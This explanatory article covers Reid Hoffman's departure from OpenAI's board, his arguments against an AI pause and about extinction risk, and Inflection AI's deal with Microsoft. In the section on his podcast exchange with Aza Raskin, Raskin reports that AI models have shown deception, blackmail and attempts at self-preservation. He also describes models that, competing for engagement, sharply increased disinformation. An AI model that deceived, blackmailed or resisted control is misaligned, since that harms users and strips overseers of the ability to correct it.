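# Reid Hoffman on AI existential risk, the OpenAI board and Inflection AI

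## Hoffman's roles in AI and the exit from OpenAI's board, 2015 to 2023

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn in 2003. He helped fund OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, at its start in 2015, and sat on its board from March 2018 to March 2023. In 2022 he co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI. He has also written and spoken at length about existential risk from AI, the chance that it will kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The usual fear is of a system far more capable than people that pursues something its makers did not intend. In 2023 Hoffman opposed a pause in AI development, and in September 2026 he called the risk "genuine".

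He had several interests in the AI industry when he took those positions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reid G. Hoffman*, a short profile, dates his arrival at the venture capital firm Greylock to 2009. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the following year. Microsoft then became OpenAI's main corporate investor. Inflection, which Hoffman founded with Mustafa Suleyman, started inside Greylock and made a chatbot called Pi. By the end of 2022, he was a director of OpenAI and of its biggest backer, a partner in a firm that funded OpenAI's customers, and a founder of one of its rivals.

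### How a nonprofit board came to control a company

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early governance comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, finding that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By then the case had made public thousands of pages of emails, messages and testimony.

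The early emails show that OpenAI's founders were thinking about extreme risk. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a June 2015 message in which Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an AI lab where safety would be "a first-class requirement". In November 2015 Musk wrote of AI as "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". That month Altman planned to make the board a check on the organisation from the start, with bylaws requiring its consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

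OpenAI incorporated in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that roughly equals or surpasses human intelligence) benefits all of humanity. According to Fortune (2023), Hoffman was among the people who "invested millions to get the lab rolling". He became more important to OpenAI as Musk withdrew. In August 2017 Musk told his money manager to keep withholding a regular quarterly donation of $5 million, and in February 2018 he left the board. Hoffman joined it the next month. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who later became an OpenAI director, emailed Musk that the first funding round would probably be largely Hoffman's money.

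That round was for a new kind of for-profit company, which OpenAI set up beneath the nonprofit in 2019 because training large models cost more than donors would give. Investors could take a share of the company's profits up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 2,000 percent, or $20 billion. Investors lacked the protection shareholders normally expect. An August 2018 term sheet, which Field lists among the exhibits, stated that the directors' legal duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that the company had no obligation to make a profit. It suggested that investors think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

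A handful of nonprofit directors could dismiss the chief executive of OpenAI, a very valuable company, without asking the people who had financed it. Altman held no equity, so he had no shareholder votes to use against them. Who sat on the board and who left it therefore mattered more at OpenAI than at an ordinary startup, where investors and founders usually hold the votes.

### The reason Hoffman gave

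Hoffman announced his departure in a LinkedIn post on Friday, 3 March 2023. Dastin (2023), in *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*, reported for Reuters that Hoffman wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools. The post named two of them, Tome, which made a presentation generator, and Coda, which made document software. Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* quotes the passage in which Hoffman asked whether his seat might "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement", meaning that companies he backed might seem to get better treatment from OpenAI than their competitors.

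This was a real and growing problem. In the same week, NECN reported, OpenAI had set a price of about a fifth of a cent for 750 words of output, cheap enough for many startups to build on its models. A director would ordinarily know about prices and releases before those startups did. Hoffman wrote that OpenAI had avoided conflicts so far and that leaving would let him "proactively put to rest" any later ones. He called himself an "ally" of the company. Altman replied publicly, Dastin noted, that he looked forward "to much more collaboration in the future!"

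The quoted passages concern Greylock's portfolio and do not discuss Inflection. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, says that Hoffman also mentioned founding the rival company in the post. Meyer nonetheless attributes the resignation to Hoffman's wish to invest in OpenAI's customers.

### The other account

A different account of Hoffman's exit appeared on 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to go and had been "adamant" about it, and that Hoffman was unhappy. They did not state Altman's motive, but the article consistently treats the conflict as being about Inflection. One source said Hoffman had played down his role in Inflection, telling people the company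 existed largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond.

The anonymous accounts from the crisis deserve some suspicion, because people close to either man had reasons that weekend to explain why Altman had so few allies on the board. The court evidence that came out in January 2026 is more reliable, because some of it predates the exit and nobody wrote it for publication.

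*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces an October 2022 exchange among Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever wrote of Hoffman that he "felt betrayed by him founding a direct competitor". He was particularly stung that Hoffman had told him he could not imagine Sutskever objecting. Altman replied with a list of pros and cons. The pros were that Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would", had been instrumental in the first Microsoft deal, and was "generally a good board member". The cons were that Altman thought Hoffman liked to collect status and had made a careless decision so that he could call himself a co-founder. Altman also believed that Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection.

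The exchange shows that Inflection was a source of tension inside OpenAI five months before Hoffman left, but it does not show Altman demanding a resignation. If anything, Altman was the milder of the two, and he suggested asking new investors, rather than Hoffman, for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. Either attitudes hardened between October and March, or Semafor's sources overstated how firm Altman was.

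Testimony from Helen Toner, a director at the time, suggests what may have changed. In a deposition that Heath quotes, Toner said the board had several conversations between the summer of 2022 and April 2023 about which outside interests a director could have. It decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI's. Under that test, backing Tome and Coda would not have disqualified Hoffman, because they bought access to OpenAI's models, but his involvement with Inflection fairly clearly would have, because it trained its own. Toner did not date the decision more closely, so it may have come after Hoffman had left, but the discussions were under way while he was still a director.

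Zilis, another director with a tie to a rival, also resigned in March 2023, the month Musk started his own AI company, xAI. In a text to a friend on 25 February, later an exhibit at the trial, Zilis wrote about having to leave the board and said that Musk's effort had become well known. Hoffman and Zilis were both linked to competing laboratories, and their departures within weeks of each other look more like the result of a policy than a coincidence.

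### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts differ most over who initiated the exit. Hoffman presented it as his own decision, made early to avoid trouble, while Semafor's sources described a request that he resented. Both could be partly true, since a director under pressure to resign can still choose to leave quietly and announce the least awkward of several honest reasons. Hoffman had conflicts of interest over both Greylock's companies and Inflection, and the Inflection conflict was more serious by Toner's test. Most likely, Inflection made his position untenable and Altman pressed him to leave, with the portfolio companies serving as the polite explanation. However, the only evidence that Altman insisted on the exit, rather than just being irritated with Hoffman, is a single article with unnamed sources.

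Neither account mentions one large conflict of interest. Hoffman had sat on the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft at the same time for five years, including when Microsoft negotiated a further $10 billion investment. Musk's lawyers later argued that this overlap broke section 8 of the Clayton Act, the American antitrust provision that bars one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) records the complaint, and the judge refused the injunction Musk wanted. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* quotes federal antitrust enforcers, who had sided with Musk on the narrow point that a director's resignation does not by itself dispose of such a claim.

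Hoffman gave up his OpenAI board seat but kept his Microsoft one until 2026, serving about a decade in all. Inflection's assistant also competed with Microsoft's Copilot products. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist whom Meyer interviewed about the Microsoft seat, said that recusal from particular votes would probably not resolve such a conflict, since "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School described a looser norm, in which a director discloses the conflict, the board decides whether to accept it, and the director leaves the room when necessary. OpenAI seems to have held Hoffman to something close to Minow's standard, while Microsoft's approach seems to have been close to the norm Chia described.

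Hoffman did not say that he left because OpenAI was moving too fast or too slowly, and Semafor's sources did not say that Altman wanted him out over any disagreement about danger. The October 2022 messages are about loyalty, status and competition. None of this suggests that Hoffman resigned in protest over existential risk, or that his optimism about AI led to his losing the seat.

### The board that removed Altman

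The exit did affect which directors were left to judge such questions. OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman, left that year, as Fortune (2023) reported the day after Altman's removal. Nobody replaced them, which left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

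The seats stayed empty because the directors could not agree on who should fill them. They considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background" and contributed significantly to the deadlock. Altman also tried to shrink the board further. In April 2023, a month after Hoffman left, he emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe offered access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, since Quora did not train its own frontier models and so passed the test the board had discussed. She came to think that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun asking more questions.

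D'Angelo stayed, and on 17 November 2023 the four directors other than Altman and Brockman removed Altman as chief executive. McCauley later agreed under questioning that the grounds included the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert. They also included what McCauley described as misleading statements by Altman about whether new GPT-4 features had been through safety review. These complaints were about whether the board could trust what Altman told it. Several of the incidents involved safety procedures, but existential risk was at most in the background.

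Semafor suggested that Hoffman, had he remained, "may have had enough stature to possibly stop the move". The article's commentary cited his role in building PayPal and LinkedIn, his experience of management disputes, and his greater optimism about AI than colleagues such as Sutskever. No document can settle this counterfactual. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. If a simple majority was enough, they would still have won by four to three with Hoffman on Altman's side, so Hoffman would have had to change one of their minds. If a second departed director had also stayed and backed Altman, the vote would have tied at four to four, short of a majority for dismissal.

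Sutskever's vote was the obvious one for Hoffman to try to change. Sutskever turned against the firing within days and said in his deposition that he did so "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and knew how much OpenAI depended on that partnership, so he could have made the same argument before the vote. But the four directors who removed Altman had not warned him or Brockman, their fellow directors, and might well not have told a known ally of Altman either. Sutskever had also felt betrayed by Hoffman a year earlier. Hoffman's presence would probably have made a sudden removal somewhat less likely. But the loss of three directors without a replacement, which Altman had contributed to, did more to make the removal possible than the loss of Hoffman in particular.

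## The arguments against a pause and about extinction risk, 2023 to 2025

Nineteen days after Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people had signed by that September, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Hoffman did not sign. He spent much of the next two and a half years arguing that a pause would be a mistake, and he made most of his comments about extinction as part of that argument.

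Dismissing a risk means denying that it deserves attention, while downplaying it means admitting that it exists but making it look smaller than the evidence suggests. It is easy to accuse Hoffman of either, but he rarely went as far as Vinod Khosla, another early investor in OpenAI, who in December 2023 called the existential risk from sentient AI "not worthy of conversation" (Robison, 2023).

### The case for speed

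Hoffman gave an early version of his case to the economist Tyler Cowen on 9 May 2023. In the transcript, *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023), he says he advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and national security adviser Jake Sullivan that the "slow down" narrative was "actually dangerous". He reasoned that AI helps defenders as well as attackers, so slowing down would delay protection people need. For example, if criminals use AI to imitate a child's voice and ask a parent for money, an assistant on the parent's phone can flag the call as a likely scam.

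This works only if each advance helps defence more than attack, and Hoffman gave Cowen no evidence that it does. That is plausible for phone scams but much less obvious for an engineered virus, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

He was blunter at the CogX Festival in London on 13 September 2023. *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as 'foolish'* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him calling a blanket six-month pause "an anti-humanist maneuver" and mocking the idea that "you're going to issue a letter and every human being is going to stop". His complaint about compliance was a good one, since Musk signed the letter in the same month he started xAI, so at least one prominent signatory was preparing to compete. But the letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree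 to one quickly. Hoffman said he would not do that either if he were a government. A law would bind companies that ignored a letter, though only in the countries that passed it.

"Anti-humanist" referred to the benefits that a pause would delay, mainly in medicine and education. Hoffman made this argument most strongly in January 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a public conversation, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* He said he could already see the way to a medical assistant on every smartphone that was better than the average family doctor and cost under $5 an hour to run. He said the suffering before it arrived was "all on us".

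That is a serious harm, but the pause proposed in the letter would have caused less of it than he implied. It applied to training models beyond GPT-4 and left companies free to build products on the models they had. Hoffman told Cowen that even if models stopped improving at GPT-4, there would be years of useful work in tuning them for doctors, teachers and students. By his own account, a six-month halt in training would have left most of the near-term benefits achievable.

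Prakash also paraphrases a claim that larger models are more sophisticated and therefore safer. The claim is partly reasonable, since a more capable model can be better at working out what a user means and recognising a dangerous request. But it can also do more damage when its safeguards fail. Whether it is safer overall depends on whether failures become rarer faster than they become more severe, which greater sophistication alone does not guarantee.

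### Cars before seat belts

Hoffman's favourite comparison was with cars. He told the CogX audience that if people had refused to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, everyone would have arrived by horse and carriage. He used it again at a Fortune conference that December, where he said the important thing was "to not fumble the future" (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*). There he singled out the danger of Russian interference in the 2024 election.

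The comparison describes how engineers usually make a technology safe, by releasing it, watching how it fails and fixing what they find. Hoffman also supported some government regulation. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that carmakers had resisted seat belts and that regulators had been right to require them. He also praised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

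Learning from accidents is a sensible model for AI that gives bad medical advice or helps a fraudster, but it fails for extinction. Engineers can study a car crash that kills a few people and apply what they learn to the next car. The signatories of the pause letter feared a failure that would leave nobody to study it. In these 2023 speeches Hoffman downplayed the risk, mostly by answering a fear of extinction with an example about ordinary accidents.

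### Bad actors and self-evolving bots

Hoffman ranked human misuse first among the dangers of AI. He told Cowen that "AI in the hands of bad human beings" was the thing to watch, and in January 2025 he listed rogue states, terrorists and cybercriminals who might take down the power grid. This concern made him wary of releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even though he had sat on the board of Mozilla, an open-source software organisation, for eleven years. He said that anyone with the weights can retrain the model to give advice on making anthrax, and that publishing them does not let outsiders check for flaws as publishing ordinary software code does.

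But in the Cowen interview, Hoffman also gave his strongest warning about AI that nobody controls. Cowen asked about bots that earn their own money and have no owner. Hoffman replied that autonomy was "one of the lines that we have to cross carefully" and that he paid close attention to self-improving code. He said that if someone told him a self-evolving bot was loose, he would respond, "We should go capture it or kill it today." He wanted every AI to have a person answerable for it.

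This is limited evidence of Hoffman's view of existential risk, because Cowen had asked him to set aside "destroying the world and killing people", and Hoffman said he was thinking of hacking and similar harms instead. Still, he thought a system that rewrites itself without supervision called for an immediate response. Such a system is close to what people who worry about extinction have in mind, so neither "dismissing" nor "downplaying" describes his position accurately.

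Cowen objected that nobody could enforce such a rule. He said that an owner might die or go bankrupt, that the bot might run from Estonia behind encryption, and that "you can't actually stop autonomy". Hoffman agreed that such a bot was technically feasible but still thought society should not allow it. This is in tension with his argument against the pause, which relied partly on the claim that not everyone would comply. The two positions could be reconciled on the grounds that authorities can track down a particular bot, whereas a voluntary pause depends on rivals restraining themselves. Hoffman did not draw that distinction in the interview.

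### The bloomer label

Hoffman called himself a bloomer in *Superagency*, his January 2025 book with the technology writer Greg Beato. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he explained how bloomers differ from three other groups. Doomers want to do everything possible to stop AI. Gloomers think it is inevitable and will turn out badly, with heavy job losses. Zoomers want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible. Bloomers also want to speed up but try to be "smart about risks". In Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*, he called himself a tech optimist rather than a tech utopian, because people have to shape a technology and its first versions are often not very good.

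These are attitudes, and none of them implies a particular probability of extinction. A bloomer could put the chance at one in a thousand or one in twenty, so readers can infer little from the label about how large Hoffman thought the risk was.

*Superagency* is about human agency, people's control over their own lives, and Hoffman treated the fear of extinction as part of that theme. *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him grouping "Terminator robots" with lost jobs and lost privacy as worries about agency. He replied to all of them that earlier technologies had expanded agency in the end. The car, for example, ended the freedom to ride a horse down the street but let people travel much further. That may be a fair reply to someone worried about work or privacy. It does not answer the fear of extinction, because people who have died cannot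 regain agency later, so "downplaying" accurately describes how he treated that risk.

Hoffman could state the opposing case well. Asked to argue as a doomer, he said that machines might become much smarter than people, and that either hostile humans would direct them or the machines would decide that people were in the way. Humans had rearranged the world to suit themselves, and something smarter might do the same. He then said it was "not at all clear" that superintelligence would arrive, though days earlier he had told the Associated Press that "some version of superintelligence" already existed. He was probably using the word in two senses, for narrow abilities that already exceed human ones and for a general system that exceeds them nearly everywhere, but the ambiguity makes his view less clear.

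Hoffman was harsher about the people making the argument. He said that academics who found the scale of new models frightening did not understand how that scale worked. That criticism is hard to apply to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who became one of the best-known people warning of extinction and who had spent a decade at Google.

### Driving to the airport

Michael Liedtke of the Associated Press asked Hoffman directly about Hinton in an interview published on 27 January 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025). Hoffman said he compares many risks with that of driving to the airport, which is usually the most dangerous part of taking a flight. If a risk is at "the automobile-level of percentage", he said, "then I don't worry about it that much".

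That threshold depends on whether he meant the risk of one trip or of a lifetime of driving. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration recorded about 1.26 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, so a 20-mile drive carries a risk of roughly 1 in 4 million. The agency counted about 40,900 deaths that year among some 335 million people. At that rate, the risk over a 78-year life is about 1 in 105.

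The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is 200,000 times the risk of one drive to the airport and about five times the risk of a lifetime on American roads. Such surveys are weak evidence, because the answers shift with the wording and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. The researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but it is much harder to believe that they are wrong by a factor of 200,000.

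Even at equal odds, the two risks would differ. Drivers mostly choose to drive, and a fatal crash leaves nearly everyone else alive. An existential risk threatens everyone at once, including people who never agreed to it.

Hoffman conceded some of this in the same answer. If someone told him that the risk was much bigger and could be existential, he said, that was "part of the reason you put more energy into being protective". He was therefore proposing little worry below some level of risk and more protection above it, but he did not say which side of that level AI was on. The airport comparison downplays the risk if listeners take it as a description of AI. His concession would commit him to a good deal of caution if the researchers are even roughly right.

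### Whether AI lowers the total risk

Hoffman made a more ambitious argument in a video interview, a clip of which circulated online in April 2025. An unsigned note, *The only defense against existential risk is AI*, gives the argument, apparently in tidied-up wording. Hoffman argued that humanity already faces pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, so AI should be judged by whether it raises or lowers the total risk. He accepted that there was some chance of a superintelligent system going out of control and that AI might make biological weapons easier to build. But he thought AI could also help stop pandemics and find dangerous asteroids, and that on balance it greatly improved humanity's chances.

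This is a good way to frame the problem, and it can be written as an inequality. Let *r* be the total of the other existential risks, *f* the share of them that AI removes, and *a* the new risk that AI adds. When the risks are small, adding them is accurate enough, so the total is *r* without AI and (1 − *f*)*r* + *a* with it. AI lowers the total only if *a* is less than *f* × *r*.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. The three risks other than AI add up to about 3.5 percent. If AI eliminated all three, its own risk would have to be below 1 in 28 for Hoffman's argument to succeed. The limit would be about 1 in 57 if AI removed half of that risk, and about 1 in 113 if it removed a quarter.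 Ord's figure for AI is nearly three times the highest of these limits. Adding everything else on his list, including unforeseen dangers, brings the other risks to about 9 percent, still slightly less than his 10 percent for AI.

Ord put the risk from asteroids, one of Hoffman's examples, at 1 in a million, so even perfect asteroid defence would offset almost nothing. Engineered pandemics make up about 94 percent of the 3.5 percent. Hoffman's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI does more to stop engineered pandemics than to help people start them, and he had conceded that it might help people start them.

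Ord's numbers are one careful person's judgement. If the risk from AI were put at 1 percent instead, AI would need to remove only about 28 percent of the other risks to lower the total risk, which is not absurd. But someone who holds that estimate was not very worried about AI to begin with. Anyone who shares Ord's estimate will find little reassurance in the argument. Hoffman did not give an estimate of his own.

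The comparison itself also has a problem, because Hoffman compared a world with AI to a world without it, while the signatories of the pause letter wanted AI to arrive more slowly. Suppose that AI would remove all of that 3.5 percent risk as soon as it arrived, and that the risk is spread evenly over the century. A six-month delay would then add about a 1 in 5,700 chance of catastrophe. For someone who accepts Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI, the delay would be worth it if it cut that figure to just under 9.98 percent, which extra safety research could plausibly achieve. But a pause would not be worth it if it made AI even slightly more dangerous, and Hoffman's best reply was that it would.

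The same month, his website carried a piece headlined *No, AI isn't coming to destroy us*. It is the closest thing to outright dismissal under his name in these years. The summary refers to Hoffman in the third person, so an editor may have written the headline. It is much more confident than his argument in the clip, where he called the risk "not zero" and based his case on weighing it against other risks.

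### The exchange with Aza Raskin

Hoffman gave that reply in full on his own podcast, *Possible*, in late 2025, after campaigners released another open letter. His guest was his friend Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, the feature that makes social media feeds endless, and has since become a critic of the industry. The transcript is in Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*.

Raskin said that companies were releasing the most powerful and least understood technology ever made, faster than any before it and "under the maximum incentives to cut corners on safety". Models had already shown deception, blackmail and attempts at self-preservation. He argued that people who talk about beating China imagine a race towards a controllable weapon, when nobody has shown that they can control AI. He declined to say yes or no when asked whether he supported a pause. He wanted developers and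 governments to find a way to coordinate, because otherwise competition would determine how they built AI.

Hoffman replied that in a classic discussion he would have put the chance of Raskin's scenario at zero, but he thought it was "above zero" and called that "stunning". He rejected the 60 percent chance of extinction that he attributed to Hinton. Hinton has more often given a figure of 10 to 20 percent, so rejecting 60 percent rules out very little. Hoffman then called pause letters "frankly dumb". He said that developers who care about humanity slow down in response to such an appeal while the others carry on, which leaves the technology in the hands of those who ignored it. He added that this was true of some American developers as well as China.

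This is Hoffman's best argument against a pause in these years, because it holds even if the risk is large. If careful laboratories stop and careless ones do not, more danger is a reason to keep the careful ones in front. However, the argument depends on the leading laboratories being careful enough for their lead to matter. Raskin doubted this. He had concluded from his experience with social media that "incentives eat intentions", meaning that well-meaning founders shape a product only briefly before competition takes over. Hoffman agreed, but said that this happens at scale.

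Raskin also challenged the emphasis on bad actors. He described an experiment in which researchers told AI models to be safe and not to lie, and had them compete for attention on social media. By his account, the models gained about 8 percent in engagement while increasing disinformation by 188 percent. He feared that even without terrorists, many ordinary AI agents competing for profit would bring out the worst in people, and that this was itself an existential danger. Hoffman said he did not share "that level of alarm" but considered the problem "very serious".

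Hoffman and Raskin agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. Both wanted the law to make AI companies answer set questions about the harms their products cause. Hoffman would have auditors check the answers and let governments see them in confidence. Such a rule fits his view of the race better than a pause would, because a company that discloses its test results loses little ground to a rival that does not. He dismissed complete control over AI as a "chimera" and asked critics to propose measures that would improve the odds while the race continued. Raskin wanted to change the race itself, and he thought the most outdated assumption in AI was that humanity would muddle through, as it had with the industrial revolution.

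## Inflection AI, the Pi chatbot and the Microsoft deal, 2022 to 2026

Competitors had recently overtaken Inflection AI, one of Hoffman's own companies. It had set out to build a personal AI, a conversational assistant that helps one person across daily life. It raised more than $1.5 billion, but two years after its founding most of its staff were working for Microsoft.

### A supportive companion

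Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the Google laboratory DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Suleyman became chief executive, Simonyan became chief scientist, and Hoffman took a board seat. *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) describes their first plan as an AI "chief of staff" that would manage someone's personal and professional life.

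The chatbot they released in early May 2023 did much less. Pi, short for "personal intelligence", offered conversation, friendly advice and brief information, and Gizmodo noted that it could not write code. Suleyman treated these limits as a selling point. In *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, Konrad quotes him as saying that "being mundane rocks". In *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, Kahn (2023) found this jarring at a time when most AI startups were boasting about how capable their software was.

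Inflection put much of its effort into Pi's personality. *The Rise and Fall of Inflection's Emotionally Intelligent Chatbot*, by Gary Rivlin (2025), a journalist who followed the company for a book, describes a "personality team" that included engineers, two linguists and a former advertising creative director. The team listed traits that Pi should have, such as kindness, and traits it should avoid, such as arrogance. People then gave Pi's answers numerical scores, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

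Pi was consistent with Hoffman's wariness of autonomous AI. A week after the launch, he told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that AI which amplifies a person's abilities was something "we should just do".

On 29 June 2023 Inflection AI (2023) announced $1.3 billion in new funding from Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia. It had raised $225 million earlier, for a total of $1.525 billion. The deal valued the company at $4 billion, according to an unnamed source in a story carried by the Deccan Herald. Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it believed was the world's largest AI cluster. VentureBeat put Meta's cluster at 16,000 chips.

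Inflection's models were respectable. The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023) relays the claim that Inflection-1 was about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024, and the company said it came close to GPT-4 using 40 percent as much training compute.

In its announcement that day, Inflection also reported that Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users. OpenAI had claimed 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT four months earlier. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the UK merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ranks Pi tenth among 14 chatbot websites by visits from British users in February 2024, well behind the ninth. Pi's visits had barely grown since January, while many of its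 rivals were growing quickly. These figures exclude mobile apps, so they are only a rough guide to Pi's size, but the regulator's separate data on active users also suggested that Pi was small and not catching up.

### Why Inflection could not continue alone

Hoffman and Suleyman met in the autumn of 2023 to discuss the company's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). They had closed the $1.3 billion round only months before. Rivlin reports in *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond* that by early 2024 the founders had concluded they needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months alone, and perhaps $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Microsoft, Google and Meta each had tens of billions in cash.

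With six million monthly users, $2 billion a year is about $333 per user. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. If every Pi user had paid that much, Inflection would have taken in $1.44 billion a year, more than half a billion dollars short of $2 billion. But Pi was free, and after the launch Suleyman said that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024).

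Hoffman had already more or less described the problem in May 2023, when Cowen asked him what was holding AI back from its next stage. He answered "compute, then talent, then data", where compute means the processing power needed to train and run models. He added that the leading companies also learn how to organise their computers, so money alone does not close the gap. Inflection had bought a great deal of compute but would have to keep buying more to stay level with the leaders.

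Compute made staying in the race expensive, but that does not explain why Inflection struggled to raise the money when other startups, notably Anthropic, went on to raise far more. An investor considering another $2 billion would have had good reason to hesitate, because Inflection's main advantage was Pi's emotional intelligence, which had no agreed measure and which rivals might be able to copy. When the Competition and Markets Authority asked rival developers about it, most could not say how good Pi was. Several said that they were not concentrating on emotional intelligence or that it was only one factor among others, and many said that other companies' chatbots had it too. The regulator concluded that competitors could readily copy Pi's features if customers came to value them.

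### What Microsoft bought

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, so Inflection was already negotiating its break-up when it announced its best model six days later. The deal became public on 19 March. Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the startup's 70 employees, and agreed to pay $650 million, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup.

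According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*, Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, which left Inflection free to license it to others. The remaining $30 million was for a waiver in which Inflection promised not to sue over the hiring. The UK regulator's decision redacts the sums but describes other parts of the deal. Microsoft would not make the job offers until the waiver was in place. It also enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the departed staff to keep Inflection's systems running.

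Microsoft told the regulator that it did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users, and the agreements did not transfer Pi's user data. Microsoft did take on the staff and computing clusters. Of Hoffman's three constraints, it therefore acquired compute and talent but not Pi's data, which fits his ranking fairly well. The regulator would have put talent first. It considered the development team the core of any such business, because models and chatbots go out of date quickly without people to improve them.

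The price was about 16 percent of Inflection's $4 billion valuation and a little more than one day of Microsoft's 2023 revenue, which totaled about $212 billion.

### How investors could have come out ahead

Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would "have a good outcome today". Silicon UK, citing The Information, reported that investors in the $225 million round were receiving 1.5 times their money and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. Those returns total about $1.77 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid.

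If Inflection had passed on the entire $650 million to its investors, paying the early ones in full would have taken $337.5 million. The remaining $312.5 million would have given the later investors 24 cents for each dollar they had put in. Paying them in full would have required another 86 cents per dollar, or about $1.1 billion, from somewhere else.

Part of the answer is that the reported multiples include the Inflection shares that investors kept. Money that Inflection had not spent may account for some of the rest. The June 2023 round was a mix of cash and cloud credit, according to a Reuters report relayed by DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023), so the company never had $1.5 billion in cash. BNN Bloomberg noted at the time that Inflection did not disclose the proportions. It is also unclear whether Microsoft, itself an investor,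 received a share of its own payment.

A source told Bloomberg that investors would be "made whole" but would not say how or when. The sums remain unexplained. The early investors could well have made a cash profit, but the later ones could have done so only if Inflection still had most of their money. Otherwise, their return of 1.1 times their investment depended on valuing Inflection's shares generously, even though the company had just lost nearly everyone who built its product.

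### Hoffman on both sides

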